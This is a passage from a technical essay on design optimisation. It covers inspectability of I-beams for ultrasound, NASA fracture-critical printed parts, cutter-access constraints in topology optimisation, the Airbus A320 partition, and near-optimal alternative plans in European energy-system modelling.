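| 20 | 82 | 47 | 4 | 22 | 5 | 5.01 | about 90% |
| 28 | 69 | 45 | 5 | 25 | 4 | 5.21 | about 60% |

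The lowest sensitivity rises by about 70%, from 3.08 to 5.21. The paper's conclusion gives a factor of two, which these figures do not support. Sensitivity is lowest around the inside corners, which are less sharply notched in the highest-scoring beams.

The stiffness estimates come from the standard formula for the bending resistance of an I-section,

$$I = \frac{W L^3 - (W - T)(L - 2F)^3}{12}$$

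where $L$ is the depth, $W$ the flange width, $F$ the flange thickness and $T$ the web thickness. They leave out the corner pieces and use dimensions rounded to whole pixels, so they are rough. The pattern is clear all the same. I-beams are stiff because most of their bending resistance comes from the flanges, far from the middle. The optimiser moved metal from the flanges to the web and, in the last run, made the whole beam shallower.

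The first change, enlarging the corner piece by one pixel, raised the lowest sensitivity by 21% and left the stiffness unchanged, so the original beam had room for improvement. The last change, widening the band from 20 to 28 pixels, raised the lowest sensitivity by only 4% and removed roughly a third of the remaining stiffness. A structural engineer who saw both figures would probably have stopped at 20 pixels. The genetic algorithm kept widening the band because its score did not include stiffness, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem describes for any omitted attribute.

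### Letting the whole outline move

Five numbers can describe only a narrow family of beams. For more freedom, Singh and colleagues turned to the level-set method. It represents a shape by a function $\psi$ that is negative inside the part, positive outside and zero on the boundary. To change the shape, the program changes $\psi$:

$$\frac{\partial \psi}{\partial t} = -v\,M\,|\nabla\psi|, \qquad v = \frac{1}{E(x)} - \lambda - \frac{1}{\Lambda}\big(V - V_{\text{req}}\big)$$

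Where $v$ is positive, $\psi$ falls and the boundary moves outwards; it moves inwards where $v$ is negative. The first term is large where sensitivity is low. The last term moves the boundary inwards when the part has too much material and outwards when it has too little. The program updates $\lambda$ and $\Lambda$ after each step to give the volume increasing weight. $M$ is 1 inside the permitted band and 0 elsewhere, so nothing outside the band changes.

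This procedure differs slightly from the stated objective because it works on $1/E$ all along the boundary. Weak places have the most influence, but the single weakest point does not decide the result alone. The lowest sensitivity still rose in every case tried. A square that could take any shape of the same area became nearly a disk after 106 steps, which took about 30 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer. Its lowest sensitivity rose by about 30%. With a band 4 pixels wide, the gain was about 20%.

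They then tried four common beam sections, shaped like an I, a T, a C and an L. A band of 2 pixels gave gains of up to 6.3%, and one of 6 pixels gave up to 20.4%. Corners became rounder, and the flat faces developed dents and bumps, which let sound enter and leave at more angles. These outlines would be hard to machine but easy to print.

To test whether a higher score on the map leads to better pictures of flaws, Singh and colleagues simulated a flaw at the centre of the original square and at the centre of the disk, added random noise to the signals and applied the total focusing method. The disk improved the signal-to-noise ratio by 8 decibels, so the flaw stood out from the noise about 2.5 times as strongly. The flaw was 3.0 mm wide. Its estimated width was 7.4 mm in the square and 3.9 mm in the disk, so the error fell from 147% to 30%.

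These two figures are the most impressive in the paper but the least relevant to a real beam, because nothing limited how far the square's boundary could move. The test signals also came from the same equations as the sensitivity map, so any mistake in those equations would make both the map and the pictures look better than they should. The published formulas also imply that a flaw at the centre of a perfect disk should produce no echo, because every point on the surface lies straight ahead of it and the formula for $S$ gives zero at that angle. The reported improvement is therefore puzzling. It may depend on how the program measured angles on an outline made of square pixels, and a test on real steel would settle the matter.

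### What the sensitivity score leaves out

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that strength and stiffness would need attention in practice, and suggest adding them later as constraints. In their experiments, only the limit on how far the boundary can move protects strength and stiffness. This safeguard is crude because a change of a few pixels matters much more on a flange 9 pixels thick than in the middle of a thick web.

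Singh and colleagues propose optimising stiffness and sensitivity together as the next step, but this could be difficult. Structural optimisers save weight largely by opening holes in a part, and a hole reflects sound and casts a shadow behind it. This conflict did not arise with the level-set program because it could not create holes.

They also simplified the physics by treating the metal as uniform and ignoring echoes from the part's own surfaces and the gradual absorption of sound. They placed a source and a receiver at every pixel of the outline, which would take too much time and memory in a real inspection. In a separate trial, they looked for the best ten positions on a randomly generated polygon. A simple search that moved one position at a time found a better arrangement than a genetic algorithm, with less computing. They suggest finding the best practical set of positions for each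 candidate shape while the optimiser runs.

The choice of inspection method affects the result even more. Dents and bumps help the simulated lasers, but an ordinary contact probe needs a surface without them. Cantero-Chinchilla and colleagues list a regular geometry among their nine requirements for an inspectable part, and they describe laser arrays as promising but still at an early stage. If a company optimised a beam for lasers and then inspected it with contact probes, the beam could be harder to inspect than the original design. Designers who expect to use conventional probes need a different calculation. *Ultrasonic inspection margin check for design and manufacturing* (2023), a US patent, covers one that traces rays from an ordinary array, through a coupling liquid and into a model of the part.

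Finally, the score treats all blind spots as equally serious, even though a highly stressed wall may fail from a very small crack and a lightly loaded corner may tolerate a large one for decades. Safety depends on whether inspectors can find flaws big enough to be dangerous at each location, but the sensitivity map contains no information about stress.

### Rules of thumb and a simulated score

Most designers do not have an optimiser that accounts for ultrasound, and some researchers have tried to give them simple rules instead. Mahan, Stover and colleagues (2020) worked on rules for printed parts in *Creating a design for inspectability framework*. In a later experiment from the same group, designers applied rules of thumb from the inspection literature to parts intended for pulse-echo testing, in which a single probe sends the pulse and receives the echo. The experimenters compared the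 designs on probability of detection, strength and mass.

The rules made the parts easier to inspect, but also weaker and heavier. The experimenters concluded that inspectability may conflict directly with some of designers' existing goals. Cantero-Chinchilla and colleagues describe the same experiment more favourably, saying that the parts kept a good level of structural integrity. Both descriptions can be true, since a part may lose some strength and still be strong enough. The I-beam results suggest that the loss depends on how far the designer goes. The first improvement in inspectability may not reduce performance at all, but later ones may reduce it severely.

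Gray's doubts about rules of thumb apply to these as well. In *Design For Inspection*, Juarez, Dauria and colleagues (2024), a group from NASA and its partners, propose a score based on simulated inspections instead. They say inspection specialists often meet structures that are hard to inspect, which at best requires extra effort and at worst forces an expensive redesign. They want to measure inspectability early enough to avoid both.

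Juarez, Clausse and colleagues, in *The Inspectability Metric*, set out the procedure:

- The user supplies the design and what is known about its use, including the material, the inspection requirements, the surfaces an inspector can reach and the clearance around them.
- The user breaks the design down into simpler pieces and chooses an inspection set-up.
- A program builds simulation models of the inspection and runs a standard series of tests on them.
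- The program turns the results into a score on a scale from simple to challenging.

The tests measure how well the inspection finds defects and how sensitive it is to variation. Sensitivity matters because an inspection that works only under perfect conditions will miss flaws when it is used in a hangar. Detailed simulations are slow, so Juarez and colleagues designed the tests to cover as many conditions as possible in few runs.

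They demonstrated the metric on two competing hat stiffener designs generated by structural sizing software. A hat stiffener is a rib with a hat-shaped cross-section that keeps a thin panel from buckling. The score is useful here because two stiffeners can be equally strong and light but differ in how easily an inspector can find a defect in them. Designers can then use the score to choose between them without losing strength or adding mass.

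The metric is applied to finished designs, whereas Singh and colleagues' score guides the search for a design. This makes the metric easier to introduce, because a company can keep its existing design software and add one check at the end. But if all the candidates are hard to inspect, the metric can only identify the least bad one. As a next step, Juarez and colleagues planned to apply it to a landing-gear fork for a Cessna aircraft, which a generative design program had produced. Such programs create many shapes automatically, so there are more candidates to compare. The researchers also intended to reuse the simulations later, when specialists estimate how reliably the real inspection finds flaws and write the procedures for it.

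### Accepting a part that nobody can fully inspect

Some parts will stay hard to inspect whatever the designer does. A rocket engine, for example, may need internal cooling channels that no probe can reach. Park and colleagues propose a way to judge such parts when they are fracture critical, meaning that a growing crack could cause a catastrophe. Their report includes a photograph of a printed combustion chamber that failed during a test firing.

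NASA's normal rules depend on inspection. Engineers assume that a part contains a crack in the worst possible place, just small enough for inspectors to miss. They usually assume a size that inspectors would find 90% of the time, with 95% confidence. They must then show that this crack would not grow to failure within the part's service life multiplied by a safety factor, typically four. If nobody can inspect the part, engineers have no such size to start from, so Park and colleagues consider which flaws the printer could have produced rather than which flaws inspectors can find.

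The engineers separate two sources of flaws. Every printer leaves small flaws even when it is working normally, and these are common enough to measure. Occasionally something goes wrong, such as a skipped layer of powder, and this can leave a much larger flaw. They compare both kinds with the critical initial flaw size, which is the largest flaw a given place in the part could start with and still last its service life with the safety factor.

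Suppose a printer's normal flaws are no bigger than 0.2 mm and inspectors can reliably find anything above 1 mm. If the critical size in a thin tube wall is 0.15 mm, the part is unacceptable, because flaws of that size are almost certainly present. The designer must thicken the wall or the manufacturer must improve the process. If the critical size is 1.5 mm, inspectors can find every dangerous flaw and the normal rules apply. If it is 0.5 mm, the normal flaws are harmless, but a printing error could leave a dangerous flaw that inspectors would miss. The same risk exists in any region that no inspection can reach if its critical size is well above 0.2 mm.

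For these intermediate cases, Park and colleagues ask the manufacturer to control the printing process closely and show that it stays under control. The manufacturer measures the normal flaws, probably separately for each machine, and prints test specimens alongside every part. Engineers list what could go wrong at each step of the process and find ways to prevent or detect each error. They can also calculate the probability of failure from the sizes and frequencies of the flaws, which is less pessimistic than assuming a crack in the worst place.

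The comparison can differ from one region of a part to another. In the report's example, inspectors can easily check the lightly loaded flanges, and a thick boss is hard to X-ray but carries little stress. Only the highly stressed tube walls make the part unacceptable, because normal printing flaws could cause them to fail. Comparing each region is more useful to a designer than a single score because she can see which region to change. Park and colleagues recommend that designers calculate critical sizes early and keep features that are hard to inspect away from highly stressed places. They also warn that a heavily optimised structure may carry its load through a few small regions and fail suddenly, whereas an ordinary structure might shift the load elsewhere.

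Better inspection methods may eventually reduce the number of parts that need to be shaped for ultrasound. X-ray computed tomography, which builds a three-dimensional image from many X-rays, can show internal channels. But its resolution drops for large or dense parts, and engineers have no widely accepted way to measure how reliably it finds flaws. Sensors can also monitor each layer during printing, but they raise many false alarms, partly because the laser often repairs a fault when it melts the next layer.

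Park and colleagues call their work an initial framework, and it does not replace NASA's requirements. A part that follows it still breaks the rules as written, so a review board must approve the alternative approach or the programme must accept a higher risk. NASA also has no standard figure for an acceptable probability of failure. The US aviation regulator, by contrast, sets a target of one failure per billion flights for individual titanium aircraft-engine parts that it assesses in this way. There is also interest in relaxing the inspection of parts that can be inspected. ASNT's *NASA Explores Data-Driven Approach to Risk-Informed NDE for Spaceflight Hardware* explains that the cost and delay of inspections have led to questions about whether NASA can drop some of them without adding risk.

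The weakest part of this approach is the list of possible printing errors. It covers only errors that somebody has thought of, so, like a list of design requirements, it can be incomplete. Manufacturers could fill some of the gaps by telling one another about errors they have met, but Park and colleagues observe that competition and legal concerns discourage this.

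## Tool access and repair as geometric constraints

The lasers that inspected Singh and colleagues' beams needed only a clear line to the surface. A milling cutter also needs room for the holder behind it, and a mechanic needs room for a spanner, a hand and often a forearm. An optimiser can check whether a rigid tool fits each candidate shape, because fit depends only on geometry. Repair also depends on factors that the geometry doesn't include.

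### Why stiff, light shapes shut tools out

Topology optimisation usually minimises compliance, $\varphi = f^{\mathsf T}u$, where $f$ is the list of forces on the part and $u$ the list of displacements they cause. A lower value means a stiffer part. The program has a fixed amount of material and moves it from cells where it adds little stiffness to cells where it adds more. Holes open where material adds little stiffness, including deep inside the part, and $\varphi$ does not depend on how those holes would be cut.

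The result can be far from machinable. In *Topology Optimization with Accessibility Constraint for Multi-Axis Machining*, Mirzendehdel, Behandish and Nelaturi (2020) optimised a beam that was allowed to keep 30% of the original block. A cutter working from one side could not reach 48% of the block, more than two thirds of the metal it had to remove.

Trimming a design to fit after optimising it may not work. In the earlier paper *Exploring Feasible Design Spaces for Heterogeneous Constraints*, Mirzendehdel, Behandish and Nelaturi (2019) considered a car bonnet latch that must be stiff and light, and must turn by about 20 degrees without leaving a given envelope. Topology optimisation produced a Pareto front of latches, but none stayed inside the envelope. Cutting off the parts that stuck out changed the paths that carried the load, so the latch no longer met its stiffness target. The researchers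 succeeded by first computing the largest shape that could turn freely and then optimising within it, because any latch carved from that shape can turn freely too.

A solid block is easy to machine, but adding an internal cavity to the design can create a space that no cutter can reach. The program therefore has to check tool access again whenever the shape changes.

### The Airbus partition

Airbus and the software company Autodesk applied this kind of design to a large aircraft part, the partition between the cabin and the galley of the A320. According to Autodesk, the partition had to be much lighter than the existing one, hold two fold-down crew seats, have an opening for wide items, be no more than an inch thick, and attach to the airframe in only four places.

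The "bionic partition" of 2015 replaced solid aluminium members with a lattice. Airbus (2016) reported a weight saving of 45%, or 30 kg, and acknowledged that traditional methods could hardly make such designs. *Airbus testing 3D printed partition for A320* (Aerospace Testing International, 2015) reported that the partners instead printed it in 122 pieces and seven batches, and put the weight saving at 25 kg. Every new A320 was expected to carry the partition if it passed a final test in January 2016, according to the same article.

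Additive Manufacturing Media's *Airbus Partition Built in Pieces for Weight Savings* reports that, after printing, workers still had to measure each piece individually and mill its connecting surface. Bastian Schäfer, who led the project at Airbus, said these connections were the difficulty. He also said the design was approved quickly because it used the same attachments as the old partition, so only one part needed new certification.

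Metal printing did not get cheaper as fast as Airbus had expected, Manufacturing Engineering (2020) reported, so the partners kept the generative approach but redesigned the partition for casting, using a printed plastic mould and an alloy already qualified for flight. Autodesk describes the second version as equally strong and light, and Industrial Production's *Lighter aircraft parts* reports Airbus's claim that it would cost no more than the partition then in use. The redesigned partition was still going through certification in February 2020.

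Some later accounts confuse this design with another product. In *Generative Design as a Configuration Problem*, Raines, Barton and Hicks write that manufacturing cost led Airbus to abandon the approach and that the first installed version was a carbon-fibre sandwich panel. For the cost problem, they cite the *Manufacturing Engineering* article, which describes a switch to casting. The panel comes from the Swiss company Bucher, which presents it as its own development and puts the saving at over 30%. PAX International reported on it in April 2021.

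Bucher's panel is heavier relative to its competitors than the lattice was meant to be, but it met a requirement that was not among Autodesk's five requirements. Bucher wanted to position add-on parts flexibly within set zones. The partition carries equipment such as fire extinguishers and oxygen supplies, and an airline that rearranges its cabin may value this flexibility more than saving a few kilograms.

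### Measuring how far a tool is from fitting

A yes-or-no test of access gives an optimiser little guidance, because a small change of shape usually leaves the answer the same. Mirzendehdel and colleagues instead measure how badly the tool collides. Their inaccessibility measure field gives every point $x$ in the original block the value

$$f(x) = \min_{R \in \Theta}\; \min_{k \in K}\; \text{vol}\big[\,O \cap (R,x)(T-k)\,\big]$$

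$T$ is the whole tool, including its holder, and $K$ is the part of it that cuts. $O$ is everything the tool must not hit, namely the part and the clamps that hold it. The program places a point $k$ of the cutter on $x$, turns the tool to an orientation $R$ from the permitted set $\Theta$, and computes the volume of $T$ that overlaps $O$. It repeats this for the other cutter points and orientations and keeps the smallest overlap. With several tools, it keeps the smallest overlap across all of them.

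In a two-dimensional example, with areas in place of volumes, a slot 2 units wide and 5 deep is cut into a block. The cutter is 2 wide and 3 long, its holder is 6 wide, and it can only come straight down. When the cutter touches the bottom of the slot, the holder has sunk 2 units into the block and overlaps it by 2 on each side, so the overlap area is $f = 4 \times 2 = 8$. One unit higher, $f$ is 4, and when the cutter's tip is at a depth of 3, $f$ is zero. A long enough cutter or a wide enough slot would also make $f$ zero at the bottom.

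The value of $f$ is always positive inside the finished part, which is harmless because nothing needs to be cut there. The problem is the points outside the part where $f$ is still positive, which Mirzendehdel and colleagues call the secluded region.

The access calculation is fast because, for a given orientation, the overlaps at all positions form a convolution, which a fast Fourier transform computes together. For a beam of about 500,000 cells, it took 0.48 seconds, compared with 16 seconds for the stress calculation, but it needed seven times as much memory.

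### The penalty and its cost in stiffness

The stated problem is to minimise compliance with a limit on volume and no secluded region, apart from a small numerical allowance of about 1%. The size of the secluded region jumps as the shape changes, so it has no usable gradient. Mirzendehdel and colleagues therefore add access to the sensitivity, the number that tells the program how much it gains by keeping material at each point:

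$$S(x) = (1-w)\,\bar S_{\varphi}(x) + w\,\bar S_{\text{acc}}(x)$$

Here $\bar S_\varphi$ is the usual sensitivity for stiffness, scaled to be comparable with the access term. Inside the part, $\bar S_{\text{acc}}$ equals $f$ divided by its largest value. It is 1 in the secluded region and 0 in empty space that a tool can reach. The weight $w$ is typically 0.5. A cell in a deep corner therefore gets a high score even if it carries no load, and the program tends to leave it solid or refill it.

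Because the total volume is limited, metal left in such a corner cannot be used where it would help carry the load. The table shows this effect in some of the test cases. It lists the compliance of the constrained design as a multiple of the unconstrained design's, and the secluded volume as a share of the original block.

| Part | Tool directions | Secluded volume without the constraint | Compliance ratio |
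|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | 1 | 48% | 8.57 |
| Beam | 2, opposite | 37% | 2.86 |
| GE bracket | 1, vertical | 14% | 1.66 |
| GE bracket | 2, opposite | 11% | 2.73 |
| GE bracket | 6 | 0% | 1.13 |
| Quadcopter frame | 10 | 7% | 2.45 |
| Support bracket | 10 | 18% | within 1% of 1 |

A ratio of 8.57 means that the machinable beam bends more than eight times as far under the same load. Letting the cutter approach from more directions usually reduces this loss of stiffness, and a shop can often add a direction by clamping the part again at another angle. The six-direction result for the GE bracket is odd because the paper also describes the constrained and unconstrained parts as identical.

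The volume that tools cannot reach is a poor predictor of how much stiffness a part loses when it is made machinable. The support bracket had far more unreachable volume than the quadcopter frame, yet it became machinable with almost no loss of stiffness. Presumably another shape was nearly as stiff and left the cutter enough room. An engineer can't tell how much stiffness a part will lose until she runs the optimisation with and without the tool-access constraint.

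### Supports that a cutter can remove

Access is also a problem for printed metal parts, many of which need temporary supports to hold up overhanging metal or carry heat away. Someone usually has to mill these supports off. *Topology Optimization for Manufacturing with Accessible Support Structures* (Mirzendehdel, Behandish and Nelaturi, 2021) extended the method so that a cutter can reach all of them. At each iteration, the program finds the supports the current shape needs, computes $f$ for them, and adjusts the shape. The supports do not count as obstacles, because the cutter can remove the outer ones first.

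The access weight is zero for about the first 20 iterations, then rises by 0.01 per iteration to about 0.5. Mirzendehdel and colleagues wanted the program to find a nearly optimal shape for stiffness first and then modify it gradually. The run begins with the same partial density in every cell, so an access penalty applied from the start would act on a uniform block with few of the final part's features. If a few supports remain out of reach near the end, the program adds material there directly.

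The gradual schedule does not guarantee the best design. In a two-dimensional beam, the compliance ratio was 1.53 with one tool direction and 1.37 with two, but 1.62 with eight. Extra directions only add to the feasible set, so the best possible beam cannot get worse. Mirzendehdel and colleagues explain that with eight directions the optimiser converged to a slightly worse local optimum.

For the more practical shapes, the losses were modest. Compliance rose by 2% for a quadcopter frame, by 10% or 11% for the GE bracket and by 18% for a titanium upright. The bracket also needed 35% less support material in one build direction and 7.5% less in another. But the three-dimensional beam's compliance rose tenfold in an unfavourable set-up. All these figures come from simulation.

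### From the cutter to the mechanic

A zero value of $f$ means that the tool fits at a point, but it may not be able to get there. For example, a small cutter would fit inside a large sealed cavity. Mirzendehdel and colleagues consider such cases rare in machining. They suggest extending the tool model indefinitely backwards, so that any wall behind it counts as a collision, or checking the finished design with a program that plans robot movements. Extending the model suits a straight cutter better than a mechanic's arm, which can bend round a corner to reach a bolt that a straight tool can't.

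A spanner must also turn. A hexagonal bolt head looks the same after every 60 degrees, so a simple spanner needs at least that much swing if the mechanic does not flip it over. For one bolt, a natural adaptation of the measure would be

$$A = \min_{\theta_0}\; \text{vol}\Big[\,O \cap \bigcup_{\theta_0 \le \theta \le \theta_0+60^\circ} T_\theta\,\Big]$$

where $T_\theta$ is the spanner and hand with the handle at angle $\theta$. If the engineer chooses the starting angle $\theta_0$ herself, the space the spanner sweeps is the same whatever shape the part takes. She can remove that space from the design region before the run, just as the latch designers did, and needs no penalty weight. Leaving $\theta_0$ open lets the optimiser put the clearance where it costs least stiffness, but the program must then check it at every iteration.

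For machining, $O$ contains the part and its clamps, but for repair it must contain the installed surroundings, such as a pipe near the bolt, and somebody has to update it when another team moves the pipe. Repair tools are also harder to know in advance than machining tools, because a product may pass through many workshops over thirty years.

Even a perfect access score would cover only part of maintainability. The yearly hours of repair work on a product are roughly

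$$H = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(a_i + r_i)$$

where component $i$ fails $\lambda_i$ times a year, takes $a_i$ hours to reach and needs $r_i$ hours of other work, such as finding the fault, fitting the replacement and testing it. Suppose a seal fails twice a year and takes two hours to reach and one to replace. It costs six hours a year. A bracket that fails once in fifty years, with eight hours to reach it and two to replace it, costs twelve minutes a year. Cutting the time to reach the seal to half an hour would save three hours a year, while making the bracket instantly reachable would save less than ten minutes. An optimiser that penalised both obstructions by volume alone might sacrifice a lot of stiffness for the bracket.

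Geometry mainly affects $a_i$. The failure rates come from service records, which a new design does not yet have, and $r_i$ depends on the mechanic's skill and the test equipment. A missing spare can ground an aircraft for days without increasing $H$.

Merging parts can improve access while making repairs more expensive. *Manufacturing Engineering* reports that GE's Catalyst engine uses 12 printed parts in place of 855 conventional ones. That leaves far fewer joints to reach and fasteners to undo. But when a small feature wears out, the mechanic may have to replace a large printed part instead of a cheap component.

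## Energy plans offered as many near-best alternatives

Mirzendehdel and colleagues could build tool access into an optimisation because a computer can calculate whether a cutter fits. Electricity planners often have goals that nobody knows how to calculate. A government that needs cheap, clean power also wants residents to accept the turbines and power lines, and no agreed formula predicts whether they will. Modelling to generate alternatives (MGA) leaves such goals out of the mathematics. A computer finds the cheapest plan, then looks for very different plans that cost almost as little, and people choose among them.

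### From land use to energy

The method comes from public planning. In *Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, Brill, Chang and Hopkins (1982) illustrated it with a land-use problem. They argued that a mathematical model misses some important issues because they are qualitative, not yet known, or ones that decision-makers do not reveal. They also observed that many solutions often score nearly the same on the modelled issues but differ drastically as plans, and that some may be much better on the omitted issues. In a related report that used wastewater treatment as its example, Chang, Brill and Hopkins described the aim as plans that are "good and different".

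Brill explained in 1979, in *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning*, why planners should not look only at the Pareto front. If a model omits something important, the best plan overall may not be on the front. For example, a plan that costs slightly more and emits slightly more than another would never appear on a front drawn for cost and emissions, even if it were the only plan that spared a forest.

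DeCarolis introduced the method to energy planning in a 2011 paper. According to a review table in *The Near-Optimal Feasible Space of a Renewable Power System Model* (Neumann and Brown, 2019), that paper produced nine alternatives for US electricity, each less than 25% above the lowest cost.

### How the search works

Let $X$ be the feasible set, $f(x)$ the cost of plan $x$, and $C^*$ the lowest cost. If the planner accepts a slack of $\varepsilon$, say 2%, the near-optimal set is

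$$N_\varepsilon = \{\, x \in X : f(x) \le (1+\varepsilon)\, C^* \,\}$$

The original search procedure, called hop-skip-jump, has four steps:

1. Find the cheapest plan.
2. Choose a slack and turn cost from the objective into a constraint.
3. Minimise $\sum_k w_k x_k$, where $x_k$ is the use of technology $k$ and $w_k$ is the number of earlier plans that used it.
4. Add the new plan to the list, update the weights and repeat until the plans stop changing.

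Suppose a region needs 100 units of electricity, and a unit costs 50 from wind and 52 from solar. The cheapest plan is all wind, at 5,000. A slack of 2% raises the budget to 5,100. If solar supplies $s$ units, the cost is

$$50(100 - s) + 52s = 5{,}000 + 2s$$

so $s$ can be as high as 50. Only wind appeared in the first plan, so step 3 minimises wind and produces a plan that is half wind and half solar. By then two plans have used wind and one has used solar. The next run minimises twice the wind plus the solar, arrives at the same half-and-half plan, and the search ends.

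A planner can replace half the turbines with solar for 2% more money. If she saw only the cheapest plan, she might conclude that solar had no place in the region. She has this much choice because wind and solar cost nearly the same. If solar cost 60, the same 2% would buy only 10 units of it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem concerns an optimiser that optimises its proxy as far as possible. In energy planning the proxy is cost, and MGA deliberately accepts plans that cost a few per cent more than the minimum to make room for other things people want.

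### Sixteen plans for the United States

DeCarolis, Babaee and colleagues (2016), in *Energy Scenario Exploration with Modeling to Generate Alternatives (MGA)*, tried the method on a simplified model of US power stations and light vehicles from 2015 to 2050. Cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 40% cost 0.4% more than a plan with no climate policy, and cutting them by 80% cost 1.9% more. They kept the 40% target, set slacks of 1%, 2%, 5% and 10% above the no-policy cost, and generated four alternatives at each. One plan with a slack of 1% cut emissions by 63% and cost 0.6% more than the cheapest plan that met the 40% target.

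The results depended on how the program measured the difference between plans. When it counted how many earlier plans had used each technology, the plans it found used a wide variety of technologies, but every plan emitted as much as the target allowed. When it weighted each technology by its share of earlier output, the plans' emissions in 2050 ranged from 16% to 60% of the 2015 level.

Solar panels appeared in only two of the sixteen alternatives, both with a slack of 10%, and supplied at most 9% of the electricity. DeCarolis and colleagues then ran one more search with no penalty for using solar or plug-in vehicles, and solar's share reached 18% with a slack of only 2%. The sixteen plans were therefore misleading about how much electricity solar could supply at low cost, and a reader could not have known this from the plans alone.

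### What Europe can do without

Neumann and Brown searched more systematically by finding the smallest and largest amount of each technology that the budget allowed, instead of moving away from earlier plans. Their model divides Europe's electricity system into 100 regions and covers a year in two-hour steps. It builds wind, solar, gas turbines, storage and power lines wherever they reduce the total cost. They repeated this search for eight slacks from 0.5% to 10% and three emission targets, which gave 384 plans. Each plan took 6.5 hours to compute on average.

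The cheapest system without emissions costs €246 billion a year and gets 79% of its electricity from wind. Allowing costs to rise by 0.5%, or about €1.2 billion a year, lets planners raise or lower onshore wind capacity by roughly 200 GW, or offshore wind capacity by 150 GW. The table shows what they can leave out of a zero-emission system.

| Investment | Can Europe do without it? |
|---|---|
| Onshore wind | Yes, for 4% more |
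| Offshore wind | Yes, for 7.5% more |
| Solar | Yes, for 10% more |
| Batteries | Yes |
| All wind | No, at least 500 GW remains at 10% |
| Hydrogen storage | No, some remains at 10% |
| New transmission capacity | No, some remains at 10% |

The last three rows list the investments that every near-best plan shares. Hydrogen becomes essential only when the last gas turbines close, because the system then needs another way to get through long periods of little wind and sun. In the model, a full hydrogen store can run for 168 hours and a full battery for six. Even the plan with the least new transmission includes a link of up to 15 GW between northern and southern Germany. If emissions fall by only 80%, a system that costs 2% more needs no new transmission capacity.

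Readers of such a table may wrongly think they can combine the extremes, a problem that *Modelling to Generate Continuous Alternatives* (Lau, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out for ranges in general. Suppose the region in the worked example could also buy electricity from biomass at 54. Within the 2% slack, solar could supply up to 50 units or biomass up to 25. Doing both would cost 5,200 and use twice the slack. Europe can likewise give up onshore wind or offshore wind, but not both.

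The same caution applies to Neumann and Brown's searches for individual countries. With a 95% cut in emissions, any one country could refuse any one generation or storage technology without raising the total cost more than 5% above the lowest. Its neighbours would have to make up the shortfall, so the result does not show that every country could refuse onshore wind at the same time.

### Mapping the whole set

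People rarely want a plan with as much solar as possible. Many would prefer a compromise, which a search for extremes misses. Pedersen, Victoria and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling all alternative solutions for highly renewable energy systems*, set out to map all the plans between the extremes as well.

The method relies on convexity. In a model made of linear equations and limits, any blend of two near-optimal plans is also near-optimal. For instance, the plan halfway between the all-wind plan and the half-solar plan has 25 units of solar and costs 5,050. The program starts from the extreme plans and computes the smallest convex shape that contains them. It then searches outwards at right angles to each face of the shape. If it finds a plan beyond a face, it enlarges the shape and repeats the search until the volume almost stops growing. Finally, it samples plans evenly from the whole shape,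 which takes very little computing.

They applied this to a model of 30 European countries, with a 95% cut in emissions and 10% slack. Mapping the shape took 244 model runs, while searching only for extremes took 12. They drew 500,000 plans from the shape, and wind and solar capacity each varied by more than 1,000 GW across those plans.

With so many plans, a planner can see how one choice restricts another. Pedersen and colleagues measured national self-sufficiency with a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every country generates as much electricity as it uses over the year and 1 if a single country generates everything. Plans with a coefficient below 0.15 all had about 150 GW of backup gas capacity. Without that limit, backup capacity could vary much more.

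They also interpret the density of plans, regarding an amount of wind that many plans share as robust and more likely to come about. Lau and colleagues reply that how often a value appears among the alternatives has no bearing on how likely or feasible it is in reality. The claim about robustness seems reasonable, because a planner who can reach a wind target in many ways can lose a site or two and still reach it. The claim about likelihood is much weaker, because governments do not choose plans at random.

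The set of near-best plans still depends on assumed prices, which are uncertain. Neumann and Brown assumed that solar panels cost €600 per kilowatt, while Pedersen and colleagues assumed €254. An investment that every plan shares at one price may be optional at another. Researchers can compute the set under several assumptions and keep only the plans that appear in every result. *G-ORACLE* (Hajikazemi and Steinke, 2026) reports that Grochowicz and colleagues did this in 2023 for different weather years.

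### Measuring what the search has missed

Most searches stop after a fixed number of runs, whether or not they have found everything important. Turan, Moret and Bardow (2025), in *ORACLE*, introduced a method that measures how much could still be missing. It keeps two approximations of the near-optimal set. The inner one, $\mathcal{I}$, contains all blends of the plans found so far, so everything in it is near-optimal. The outer one, $\mathcal{O}$, contains everything that the program has not yet ruled out. The true set lies between them, and the largest gap is

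$$d = \max_{z \in \mathcal{O}} \; \min_{y \in \mathcal{I}} \; \lVert z - y \rVert_\infty$$

Here $z$ and $y$ are lists of capacities, and the distance between them is the largest difference in capacity for any one technology. At each step the program takes the point of $\mathcal{O}$ that is furthest from $\mathcal{I}$ and uses the energy model to find the nearest plan within the budget. It adds that plan to $\mathcal{I}$ and, if the point was over budget, cuts the point off from $\mathcal{O}$. It stops when $d$ is small enough.

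In the wind and solar example, the program starts with only the all-wind plan, and solar could be anywhere from 0 to 100 units. The furthest point from that plan is 100 units of solar, so $d$ is 100. The nearest plan to that point within the budget has 50 units. The inner approximation now runs from 0 to 50, the program rules out everything above 50, and $d$ drops to zero.

Turan and colleagues tested the method on a model of Switzerland in 2050 with six power technologies. The gap fell to 1 GW after 30 steps and to 0.1 GW after 144. None of the five other methods got the gap below 1 GW in 200 runs, and hop-skip-jump hardly reduced it. A search that began with the extremes and continued in random directions never produced a plan close to one with moderate amounts of solar, wind and gas. Its closest plan had a lot of wind and no solar, so a reader might have thought the moderate mixture was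 too expensive.

This comparison probably makes some of the older methods look worse than they are. The random searches' inner approximations had almost the same volume as ORACLE's. Their large gaps came mainly from outer approximations that were too loose to prove that the searches had found most of the set. Turan and colleagues also looked for missing plans by comparing individual plans, but a blend of the plans the random search found might have come close to the moderate mixture.

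In ORACLE, finding the furthest point is itself a hard optimisation problem, and it gets harder as the number of known plans grows. Hajikazemi and Steinke proved that the furthest point is always a corner of the outer approximation, so their program keeps a list of the corners and measures the distance from each. On a European model with eight technologies and a slack of 5%, this took at most 7 seconds per step. ORACLE's calculation took more than eight hours at step 94, when the gap was still nearly twice the target.

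The new method needed 247 steps to reduce the gap to 4% of each technology's range. Each step requires two runs of the energy model, and at the median times reported, the whole search would take a little over a day. The remaining gap is also large for ordinary fixed solar panels. Their capacity ranged from 184 to 1,290 GW, so 4% of that range is 44 GW.

### Blending plans in real time

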